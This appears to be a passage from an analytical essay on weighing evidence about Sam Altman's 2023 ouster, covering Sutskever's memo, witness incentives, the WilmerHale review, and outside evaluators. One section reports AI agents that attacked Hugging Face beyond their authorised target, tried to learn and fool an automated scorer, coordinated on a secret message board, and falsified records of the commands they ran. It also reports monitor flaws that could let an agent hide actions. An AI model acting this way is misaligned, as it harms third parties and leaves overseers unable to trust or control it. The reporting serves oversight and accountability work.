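| The start-up investor Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, describing a conversation with Brad Lightcap | Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Greg Brockman |
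| Altman subtly retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Apparently Murati | Diane Yoon, who attended their meetings |

He had not spoken to any of the four people in the last column about these claims. When Eddy asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him and that he "fully believed the information that Mira was giving" him.

The claim about Y Combinator was the weakest of these, since it passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever before it reached the directors. They could have asked Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator. He wrote in May 2024 that it had not fired Altman but had asked him to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI, both of which he had been running. The two accounts might describe the same events, because someone who has to give up one of two jobs can seem to have been pushed out. But the memo gave misbehaviour as the reason, and Graham's account doesn't support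 that.

Details can also change in retelling even when nobody means to mislead. In its summary of the magistrate's order, MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) describes the second memo as written by Brockman, but Sutskever wrote it about Brockman. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* describes Murati as recalling Musk "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives, though she was talking about Altman. Professional reporters working close to the source made these errors, and a complaint passed around an office by word of mouth will probably pick up more.

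In the memo, Sutskever also suggested that the directors talk to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and named a third, Peter Welinder, as a witness. He didn't know whether anyone had contacted McGrew or Ryder, and as far as he knew nobody had spoken to Welinder about these matters. He recalled no discussion among the directors about interviewing the people he had named. If the directors did no interviews, they are partly to blame for the memo's claims going untested.

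His most candid answers concerned GPT-4 Turbo, the model that Altman had allegedly said could skip the safety board. Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed submitting the model to the safety board. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, adding that he had thought he knew at the time. He also didn't know whether the safety board had reviewed the model. When Eddy asked whether relying on second-hand knowledge had been a mistake, he replied that such knowledge can be very useful but is "an invitation for further investigation".

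He conceded that he didn't know whether parts of the memo were true, and OpenAI's defenders can fairly use that against it. But he didn't retract the memo or say that those parts were false. Eddy also asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, and he said no.

### What he saw himself and what Murati confirmed

At least one episode in the memo involved Sutskever directly. He wrote that Altman had lied to him and set him against Jakub Pachocki, another leading researcher, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in 2024. When Eddy asked what the lie was, Sutskever said Altman had been telling the two researchers "conflicting things about the way the company would be run".

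Sutskever knows first-hand what Altman told him. Unless he was present when Altman spoke to Pachocki, he must have learned what was said from Pachocki or someone else, so a message or an interview with Pachocki would make the claim much stronger. It's also unclear why Sutskever called it lying. Altman might have changed his mind between the two conversations, or told each man about a different possibility. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had perceived the conflicting statements as lying, but Sutskever's lawyer objected that the questioning was close to harassment, and Sutskever never answered.

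In a second episode, Dario Amodei allegedly wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Sutskever thought the conditions were unfair, but admitted that he didn't know precisely what they were. Even if he was right about them, Altman's failure to refuse an ambitious colleague would suggest that he was a weak manager, not necessarily that he was dishonest.

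These episodes support the charge that Altman set executives against one another better than the charge that he lied. For the lying, the memo relied mostly on what Murati had told Sutskever. She later repeated some of her complaints under oath, so those no longer depend on his account. She confirmed the story about the lawyers and said that Altman had at times been deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times.

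Murati's testimony makes her account more reliable, because it turned a second-hand report into a first-hand one that she could face prosecution for inventing. But it doesn't corroborate the memo, because she was the memo's source. Corroboration has to come from evidence that doesn't depend on her account, such as Kwon's messages.

One of Murati's documents does count as a contemporaneous record. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of complaints, dated 30 September 2022, that she apparently gave to Altman himself, which let him respond. She wrote it more than a year before his dismissal, so she can't have made it up to justify the dismissal.

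In the list she complained of "constant panic" over projects and people, and of pressure to change priorities repeatedly. She asked Altman to raise his concerns about her area with her directly, because hearing of them from others undermined the company's leaders. The list strongly supports her testimony about chaos and about Altman undermining her. But in the passages that Field quotes she doesn't accuse him of lying, so the document can't settle that more serious charge.

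Field thinks Murati's documents mostly make her own story more confusing. After supplying much of the evidence against Altman, she was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding his return. Toner testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" once the directors acted, and seemed uninterested in telling her staff that her conversations with the board had been a significant factor in the decision. Murati had reportedly told the directors she didn't want to serve as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the dismissal, which Toner thought Murati herself was best placed to do.

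Murati's fear that OpenAI would collapse explains why she backed Altman, but her silence about her part in his dismissal is harder to defend. Hundreds of employees signed a letter saying the directors had mishandled the dismissal, and they would surely have wanted to know that its first signatory had helped build the case for firing Altman. But Toner had her own reasons to blame Murati, since the directors lost their seats partly because nobody inside the company explained their decision.

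### What the witnesses stood to gain or lose

Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, puts Sutskever's vested OpenAI shares at $4 billion in November 2023. The figure comes from a text message in which Lightcap estimated that buying out the staff would cost $25 billion without Sutskever or $29 billion with him.

In the deposition, Sutskever's lawyer told him not to say how much his stake was worth. Musk's lawyers argued that the stake could influence his testimony, and a judge ordered him to disclose its value, according to The Logic. Business Standard reported that the stake had grown to about $5 billion by November 2025 and about $7 billion by May 2026.

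Sutskever's shares give him a strong financial reason to protect OpenAI, so his 2025 criticism of its chief executive went against his own interest. It is less clear that he knowingly took a risk with the 2023 memo. He said he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about Altman's dismissal. If so, he may have thought his shares were safe.

The stake also makes it harder to judge why he changed sides. He called signing the letter for Altman's return a "Hail Mary" to save the company from destruction, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). He testified that he wasn't worried about his equity that weekend. But if OpenAI had collapsed, he would have lost both its mission and several billion dollars, so either motive could explain why he signed.

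Sutskever's reversal does not show that he stopped believing the memo, though people sometimes read it that way, because someone can fully believe an accusation and still regret how they acted on it. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that he "deeply regrets" taking part in the board's actions. He has since called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

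OpenAI was probably paying Sutskever's lawyers. He had received no bills, and said he thought it was OpenAI "because I don't know who else it would be". Companies often cover the legal costs of former directors and executives when a lawsuit concerns their old jobs, so this isn't in itself a sign of wrongdoing. If it influenced him, it should have made his testimony more favourable to OpenAI. His lawyer objected frequently to questions from both sides.

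Other interests could bias Sutskever against OpenAI. In 2024 he founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in April 2025, Observer reported. Damage to OpenAI's reputation might help his company hire researchers. But that can't explain the memo, because he wrote it months before the company existed. A lawyer for OpenAI said Sutskever has also been estranged from Altman and Brockman since the dismissal, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The estrangement could bias what he says now, although he wrote the memo before it began.

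The outside directors had no shares to protect, but OpenAI's lawyer suggested a different motive. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the dismissal, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which side had approached the other first. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the directors, where the Anthropic side expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive and that Toner seemed the keenest. The talks ended almost at once.

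Eddy also asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and its connection to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. The implication was that people with ties to Anthropic had removed a competitor's chief executive and then tried to hand over the company.

The dates don't support very well the idea that the merger motivated the dismissal. On Sutskever's account, the proposal came up after the dismissal, when hundreds of employees might have been about to leave and the directors urgently needed someone to run the company. A message dated before 16 November that discussed a merger would be serious evidence of an ulterior motive. Without one, the talks suggest that the directors liked Anthropic more than Sutskever did, and perhaps that they had planned poorly.

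A more ordinary motive deserves at least as much attention, because Altman had tried to remove two of the three outside directors. Toner testified that he proposed in April 2023 that D'Angelo leave. He tried to remove Toner herself after her research paper in October 2023. Directors who expect to lose their seats have a reason to think badly of the person trying to remove them, but they also have first-hand evidence of how that person went about it.

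Altman and his supporters also had interests. Altman stood to lose his job, and Brockman told the court that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to Observer. Since nearly every important witness had something at stake, it helps to look for points on which people with opposing interests agree. Murati, who wanted Altman back, and Toner, who wanted him gone, both said they could not rely on his statements. Their agreement is more informative than the same complaint from two people who wanted him out.

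### When three reports count as one

In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. Each report alone might do little to confirm the story, but together they can make it highly probable, because people who are wrong for unrelated reasons seldom invent the same thing. The argument fails if the witnesses copied one another.

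Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chief executive has misled the board at 200 of 1,000 companies. Before any insider speaks, the odds that a given chief executive has done so are 1 to 4. An insider reports being sure of the deception at 60% of the companies where it happened and, through error or malice, at 20% of those where it didn't. Such a report is therefore three times as likely if the deception happened as if it didn't.

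| Companies where three insiders make the charge | Charge true | Charge false | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each insider found out independently | 200 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = about 43 | 800 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = about 6 | About 87% |
| One insider found out and two repeat it | 200 × 0.6 = 120 | 800 × 0.2 = 160 | About 43% |

The calculation is quicker with odds. Each independent report triples the odds that the charge is true, so three of them turn 1 to 4 into 27 to 4. If two of the three people only repeat the first, they would say the same thing whether the charge was true or false. Their reports therefore don't change the odds, which stay at 3 to 4 after the first report.

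Real witnesses usually fall between these cases. A colleague who hears a story may check it against her own experience before repeating it, and might have rejected it. If that makes each of the two later reports 1.5 times as likely when the charge is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 27 to 16, or about 63%. Sutskever had worked closely with both Altman and Murati, so his believing her is some evidence. But he and Murati had discussed Altman's behaviour "for a long time", according to Business Standard, and people who do that may come to interpret new incidents the same way, even if neither copies the other.

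The story about the lawyers and GPT-4 Turbo shows how easily sources can be overcounted. Murati, Sutskever and McCauley have all given evidence about it, but their accounts trace back to Murati. Sutskever got the story from her. McCauley confirmed that it was one of the incidents behind the dismissal and added, according to Heath, that "we saw screenshots to that effect". Sutskever said that the screenshots about this episode all came from Murati.

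If one of the screenshots shows Kwon telling Murati in his own words that he had never given the advice, it records his account as well as hers. She would still have chosen which part of the conversation to copy, but anyone with access to the company's messages could read the whole exchange.

### What the directors knew without Murati

The directors had more than the memo. In her deposition, as Heath quotes it, McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to the dismissal: Altman's slowness in adding an AI safety expert to the board, the three approvals, the test in India, the launch of ChatGPT, the remark about Toner that he attributed to McCauley, and his claim about the lawyers.

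Only the claim about the lawyers appears to have depended on Murati's screenshots. The directors knew of the other incidents from paperwork, another employee or their own experience, so the memo being second-hand is not a good reason to dismiss the whole case against Altman.

McCauley agreed to each incident as the lawyer named it, which is less convincing than if she had listed them unprompted. Her answers establish why the directors acted, but each incident still needs its own evidence, and most of the six have only one main source. Separate sources for separate incidents make a pattern more believable, but they don't confirm one another's details the way three witnesses to the same conversation would.

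Toner gave a first-hand account of the attempt to remove D'Angelo. The directors had discussed conflicts of interest and decided that nobody should stay on the board while closely involved with a company training advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. D'Angelo's company, Quora, didn't train its own models and offered a product that used other companies' models. In April 2023 Altman nevertheless emailed the directors to say that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large. When Toner objected, Brockman gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was confusing communication inside OpenAI.

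Toner said that she then persuaded Altman by phone to discuss the communication problem with D'Angelo before trying to remove him. She said she later found out that Altman had never tried to solve the problem, and had told D'Angelo only that he disliked Quora's use of Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman had been looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had become a more active director.

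The emails should show whether the stated reason changed, and Toner can testify directly to what Altman promised her on the phone. Her claim that he didn't keep the promise is second-hand, presumably from D'Angelo, who could confirm it. Her view of the motive is an inference, and Altman may honestly have thought it awkward to have a director whose product also promoted Anthropic's models.

The directors' discovery that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund didn't depend on Murati either. Toner testified that other investors had asked D'Angelo about the fund at a dinner, that he emailed the board and perhaps other executives to understand it, and that the replies revealed the answer. Those emails are good evidence because the company should have the whole exchange, and it doesn't rely on anyone's memory.

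Toner also testified that Altman had wanted to donate several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a former congressman, while expecting Hurd to rejoin OpenAI's board. Altman dropped the idea after she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected. Toner called the proposal a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence". Her complaint about oversight is reasonable, but the proposal isn't evidence of deception, since Altman had told the directors what he wanted to do.

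### How often internal reports turn out to be right

NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines for thousands of organisations, publishes a yearly benchmark that gives a rough idea of how often companies find that their employees' reports have merit. In the 2025 edition, the typical organisation substantiated about 45% of the reports it investigated, at least in part. In recent editions, the rate has been roughly half for named reports and a little over a third for anonymous ones.

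The 45% happens to be close to the 43% that a single report produced in the invented example. Both are the chance that a charge is true after one person has made it, so an investigator who starts from 45% and then raises it because of that person's report has counted the report twice.

An "unsubstantiated" report may still be true, because investigators often close a case when they can't find enough evidence, and they can't always ask an anonymous source follow-up questions. That probably explains much of the gap between the two rates, though some people may also be more careless when nobody can hold them accountable for what they write.

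The benchmark is a loose guide to accusations against a chief executive. Many of the reports concern everyday matters such as rudeness, discrimination or unfair treatment by a manager, which employees usually know about at first hand. They are less likely to know what a chief executive told the board, which would make the true rate for accusations of this kind lower than 45%. The company also judges its own cases, and it may be slower to find against the person in charge than against a supervisor. In that case, the official rate would understate how many of these accusations are true.

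An anonymous employee can improve her report's chances by including details that investigators can check without her. At the invented lab, the engineer could give the number of the test report and the date of the board meeting. She should also say which facts she saw and which she heard from others, and log back in to the hotline to answer questions. An investigator could then compare the test report with the board papers without having to decide whether to believe her.

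## Judging investigations that the company commissions or permits

The person who compares the invented lab's test report with its board papers will probably be someone the lab has hired or let in, because outsiders rarely get either document without a court order. A company that picks its own investigator can also decide what questions to ask and how much to publish. Such an investigation can still be honest and useful, but readers need to know its terms to judge how much its findings prove.

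### What to ask about any investigation

1. Who chose the investigators, and who paid them?
2. What did the company ask them to find out?
3. Which records could they see, and who selected those records?
4. Whom did they interview, and could those people speak freely?
5. Who could cut or change the text?
6. What did the public get to read?

Readers can easily overlook what the company asked the investigators. Suppose the invented lab hires an engineering firm to judge whether its eight safety tests were well designed. The firm sees everything, interviews everyone and publishes its full report, which praises the tests. The lab can truthfully say that an independent review was favourable. But the lab did not ask the engineers whether the chief executive had told the directors about the failed test, so their report does not address that.

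### What WilmerHale was in a position to find

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for a special committee of two OpenAI directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Neither had been on the board during the dispute, which was a good reason to choose them. But they had joined under the agreement that brought Altman back, and they hired the firm on 8 December 2023, 17 days after the decision to rehire him. A finding that he had repeatedly deceived the old directors would have been awkward for them.

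WilmerHale had wide access. According to OpenAI, the firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. The documents come to only about 40 for each of OpenAI's 770 employees, but it matters more whether they included the deployment safety board's approvals and the Startup Fund's legal papers. OpenAI did not say whether they did, and it did not name anyone the lawyers interviewed. It said that "many" employees and directors had cooperated, so some may not have.

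The lawyers also had a broad task. They evaluated the management and governance issues that people had brought to the old board, plus others they found themselves. Those issues should have included most of the episodes that McCauley later said contributed to the dismissal, so the lawyers probably formed a view on at least some of those episodes.

### The published summary, line by line

On 8 March 2024 the special committee released a summary a few paragraphs long, so the public has read only the client's account of what the lawyers found.

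| WilmerHale's finding, as OpenAI published it | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A "breakdown in trust" between the directors and Altman led to the dismissal | Why did they act? | Had he given them good reason to distrust him? |
| Their public announcement accurately gave their decision and reasons | Did they state their real reasons? | Had he in fact failed to be candid? |
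| They expected to ease management problems and did not foresee destabilising the company | What did they think would happen? | Who had caused the management problems? |
| They did not act out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners | What did not motivate them? | Was what he told the board about safety reviews true? |
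| They acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond | Was the procedure fair? | What would a full inquiry have found? |
| They had the discretion to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal" | Were they allowed to dismiss him, and did they have to? | What was the conduct? |

None of these findings establishes whether any particular statement by Altman was true. Five of the six concern what the directors thought or did, and the last is a judgment of his conduct that includes no description of it.

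WilmerHale agreed that the directors acted for the reason they had announced, that Altman was "not consistently candid", without endorsing their judgement of him. This finding helps the directors because it counts against the theory that they used candour to hide another motive, such as a merger with Anthropic.

OpenAI's defenders have relied more on the finding that safety did not motivate the directors. This seems to conflict with McCauley's evidence that the three approvals, the test in India and the claim about the lawyers all contributed to the directors' decision. Both could be true if the directors thought the models were safe enough but objected to being misinformed about the reviews. The finding also covers statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not the statements to the board that the directors had complained about.

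Hardly any conduct obliges a board to dismiss its chief executive. Directors could learn that a chief executive had lied to them five times and still lawfully keep him, so the review's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" is compatible with almost any view of his honesty. Some readers thought it cleared Altman. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, wrote that the review found the board should not have fired him, which is a stronger claim than that it did not have to. Gerut also noted that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust.

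On the same day, OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline. The committee may have seen weaknesses in both areas, and a weak conflict-of-interest policy would fit the Startup Fund episode. But new boards often tighten the rules after a crisis, whatever caused it.

### A review with no written report

The New Yorker reported in 2026 that WilmerHale had never produced a written report. Critics objected that this left nothing to check the published summary against. Directors who joined later, or an attorney general, also have no written report to request. Lawyers and an OpenAI director have defended how the review was handled.

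Concern about lawsuits is an ordinary reason for reporting orally. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) note that a review can help to prove negligence in a later lawsuit if it shows that a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly. They see an advantage in using law firms because legal privilege, which protects a client's communications with its lawyers, can cover the findings. But privilege can protect a written report too, so it is a better argument for keeping a report private than for not writing one. A spoken briefing is safer from leaks, but nobody can reread it. The lawyers presumably kept notes of their interviews, so some of the evidence may survive.

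One of WilmerHale's predecessors worked on an investigation that had the opposite result. When the American energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001, its board set up a committee led by William Powers, a law school dean who joined the board for the purpose. The committee hired Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, which later merged into WilmerHale, and published a report of more than 200 pages in February 2002.

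The Powers report went through Enron's disputed deals one at a time, giving names and sums. It found that the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, had made at least $30 million from partnerships that did business with the company. It also examined what the directors could have known. Directors told Powers's committee they had been unaware that an Enron employee, Michael Kopper, controlled one of the partnerships. The committee also criticised the board for not demanding more information.

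The Powers Report on Enron disclosed the limits of its investigation. The investigating committee could not compel anyone to talk, and Fastow refused to answer most of its questions. One of its three members had sat on the board's finance committee during the period under investigation, so the other two took sole responsibility for the passages that judged the board.

Enron was bankrupt by then and under government investigation, so it had little left to protect. OpenAI was a growing business whose chief executive faced no fraud charges, so expecting 200 pages from it would be unreasonable. But it could have published a paragraph on each episode, stating what Altman told the board and what the records showed. Disclosing how many features a safety panel had approved in 2022, for example, would not have revealed a trade secret.

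### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI allowed outsiders to publish far more about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but on a narrower subject. Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. The result was METR's 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

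The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material was from 7 July onwards. The investigators could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, how its models had learned to behave this way, its handling of the incident, or the agents' later intrusion into its own systems.

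The investigators depended on OpenAI for records because they could not search its systems themselves. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the secret message board.

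The investigators then tested whether their set of transcripts was complete. They drew 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From the results, they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. This is a good check on files that a company has selected, because the company can't know which messages the investigators will draw. It doesn't rule out every gap, since the copy of the message board also came from OpenAI.

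METR's findings changed the public account of why the attack happened. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had reported in July that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a security test. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers days before the attack. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. Of 100 agents that joined at the peak, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, but 89 also wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. OpenAI's first account was therefore more incomplete than false, which is understandable because OpenAI gave it a day after discovering the culprit.

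The investigators also found that agents had falsified their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, the agent pretended to run a command while it ran something else. All the cases they found were small trials. The investigators also quoted the agents' reasoning. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary, criticised OpenAI's own report for including almost no such quotations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had also left out the instructions it gave the agents. METR partly filled that gap with a summary, which said the agents had been told to use only one specified weakness in each target.

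### How independent it was

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, except for a general description of the terms. METR's main protection was a statement on the first page about whether OpenAI had made any important cuts that the report didn't acknowledge. METR wrote that OpenAI had not. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them, and METR paraphrased some of the rest.

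METR admitted in a footnote that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions. Few investigators disclose this kind of pressure, and its presence here suggests that readers should trust the report's facts more than its tone.

The investigation also had two technical limits. The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They also had so much text to read that they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind the other 5%. Its analysis sometimes favoured the attackers. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no outright lies but wasn't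 confident it would have noticed them.

Readers discussing an online copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, disagreed about whether to call the investigation independent. One argued that it was not independent in any sense, since METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice when the first data proved inadequate, which a company trying to hide the facts would have had little reason to do. Both points seem right to me but limited, and the practical course is to rely on the report only for the seven questions.

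METR's report cannot be used to judge OpenAI's candour. METR did not examine when staff noticed the agents' behaviour or whom they told. It also did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, so it could neither confirm nor dispute its contents. METR's report does not answer California's charge that OpenAI misdescribed its safeguards, because METR had agreed not to assess those safeguards.

METR and Redwood examined one safeguard that summer, on worse terms. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent a researcher to probe the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let an agent hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted and had not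 verified its statement that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards.

An evaluator's right to disclose a cut can be valuable even when the cut is small. In a footnote to its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), METR disclosed that OpenAI had asked it to delete a comparison between a published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The request may have been routine, but investigators often discover that a company has changed its account by comparing drafts, and without the footnote readers would not have known that METR had seen any differences.

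### Evaluators who stay

Labs began to set up longer-term arrangements in the autumn of 2026. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released in late September, companies committed to four layers of oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists six signatories. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the layers as controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

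The committee is to receive reports from the external evaluator as well as from company staff. This could help directors considerably, because they would no longer depend on the chief executive to tell them about a failed test. However, the accord is voluntary and specifies no common auditor or testing method. The evaluator's job is to check whether the safeguards work, not whether executives describe them honestly.

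Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised more than this. Both companies' chief executives spoke in September of giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company announced that it had started doing so for a team from METR. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

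- **Apollo Research** tests whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).
- **Transluce** judges the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** studies the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

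The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, the two most fully described of the four. The Anthropic details come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The OpenAI details come from TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

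| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's safety practices | Four claims about whether models subvert controls |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Free with pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with others |
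| Approval before publication | None | Needed for what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and some details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| If the evaluator objects | METR can say publicly that the cuts are excessive | Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |

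METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly better for checking candour, because they cover incidents and the company's practices. TheZvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the agents' wiki, complained that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either. Those messages, written at the time, would show who knew what. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

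Anthropic doesn't offer its generous terms to every evaluator. It told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). These evaluators include the first one it embedded, Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying for the work, although the company said that pooled or government funding would be better. Reuters' sources said that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

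The labs' worry about trade secrets is reasonable, since an evaluator may later work for a competitor. Each redaction would be easier to judge if someone other than the lab defined what counts as secret. AVERI, an auditing institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A common scale like this could at least stop a lab from presenting a six-week visit as equivalent to a full audit.

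### What staff keep from reviewers

Good access to documents doesn't help much if employees are afraid to explain them. Homewood and colleagues drew on research into auditing to list why staff hold back. Some fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, some think speaking up will change nothing, and some don't want to endanger their pay. This last concern can be strongest when everyone gains from the same result. At a frontier lab, for example, a successful launch can raise the value of every employee's shares. Staff who have signed confidentiality agreements may also be unsure what they are allowed to tell a reviewer.

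Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they had kept from senior management. They recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers, and clear instructions from management about what staff should share.

OpenAI's rules for Apollo work against some of this. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches an assessor, OpenAI finds out before the two can have a proper conversation. Even when an employee is approved, Apollo may have to ask OpenAI to confirm what she said, and the question could reveal who said it. Confirmation is meant to stop assessors from publishing office gossip as fact. But OpenAI's staff have a particular reason to be careful, because the company had dismissed METR's main contact less than two months earlier. By his account, this was partly over how he communicated with METR.

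The choice of reviewer also matters. Homewood and colleagues rate evaluation firms such as METR highly for their knowledge of AI but low for experience of compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own rules. Law firms are nearly the reverse, skilled at interviewing witnesses but weak on the technology. A reviewer also has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to keep a large client or sell it other services. To find out whether an executive misdescribed a safety test, a board would probably need to hire a law firm and an evaluator together, and promise at the outset to publish their findings.

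## What press investigations and court cases add

OpenAI's board could decide what WilmerHale investigated and how much to publish, but it had no such power over the journalists who investigated Altman or over Elon Musk's lawyers. Journalists rely on people choosing to talk or share documents, while lawyers in a lawsuit can compel testimony and documents if they bear on the claims in the case.

### How The New Yorker built its case

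Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spent a year and a half on their April 2026 New Yorker article about Sam Altman, which runs to more than 16,000 words. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss the article in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, for the legal site Lawfare, under the headings of possible fraud, safety and national security, so the article is only partly about candour towards directors.

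Reporters usually build such a case one event at a time. When a source describes a meeting, for example, the reporter asks who else was there and whether anyone wrote anything down. The reporter then asks a second person what happened, ideally without revealing the first account, and checks both accounts against any documents. Before publication, a fact-checker puts each allegation to the person accused, and the article includes the response.

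Farrow said in a WNYC Studios radio interview, *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, that the reporters had talked to more than 100 people close to Altman, and to Altman himself more than a dozen times. They also had Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of other documents. In his post announcing the article, reproduced by IBTimes UK, Farrow described those pages as "related to a close colleague". He almost certainly meant Dario Amodei, whose notes the article quotes, so the figure doesn't mean that the reporters had 200 pages of board papers or safety reviews.

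A hundred interviews are also weaker evidence than a hundred independent accounts. Sutskever's memos had been circulating privately in Silicon Valley, according to the interviewer in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. Anyone who had read them before talking to Farrow might have repeated their claims without realising it.

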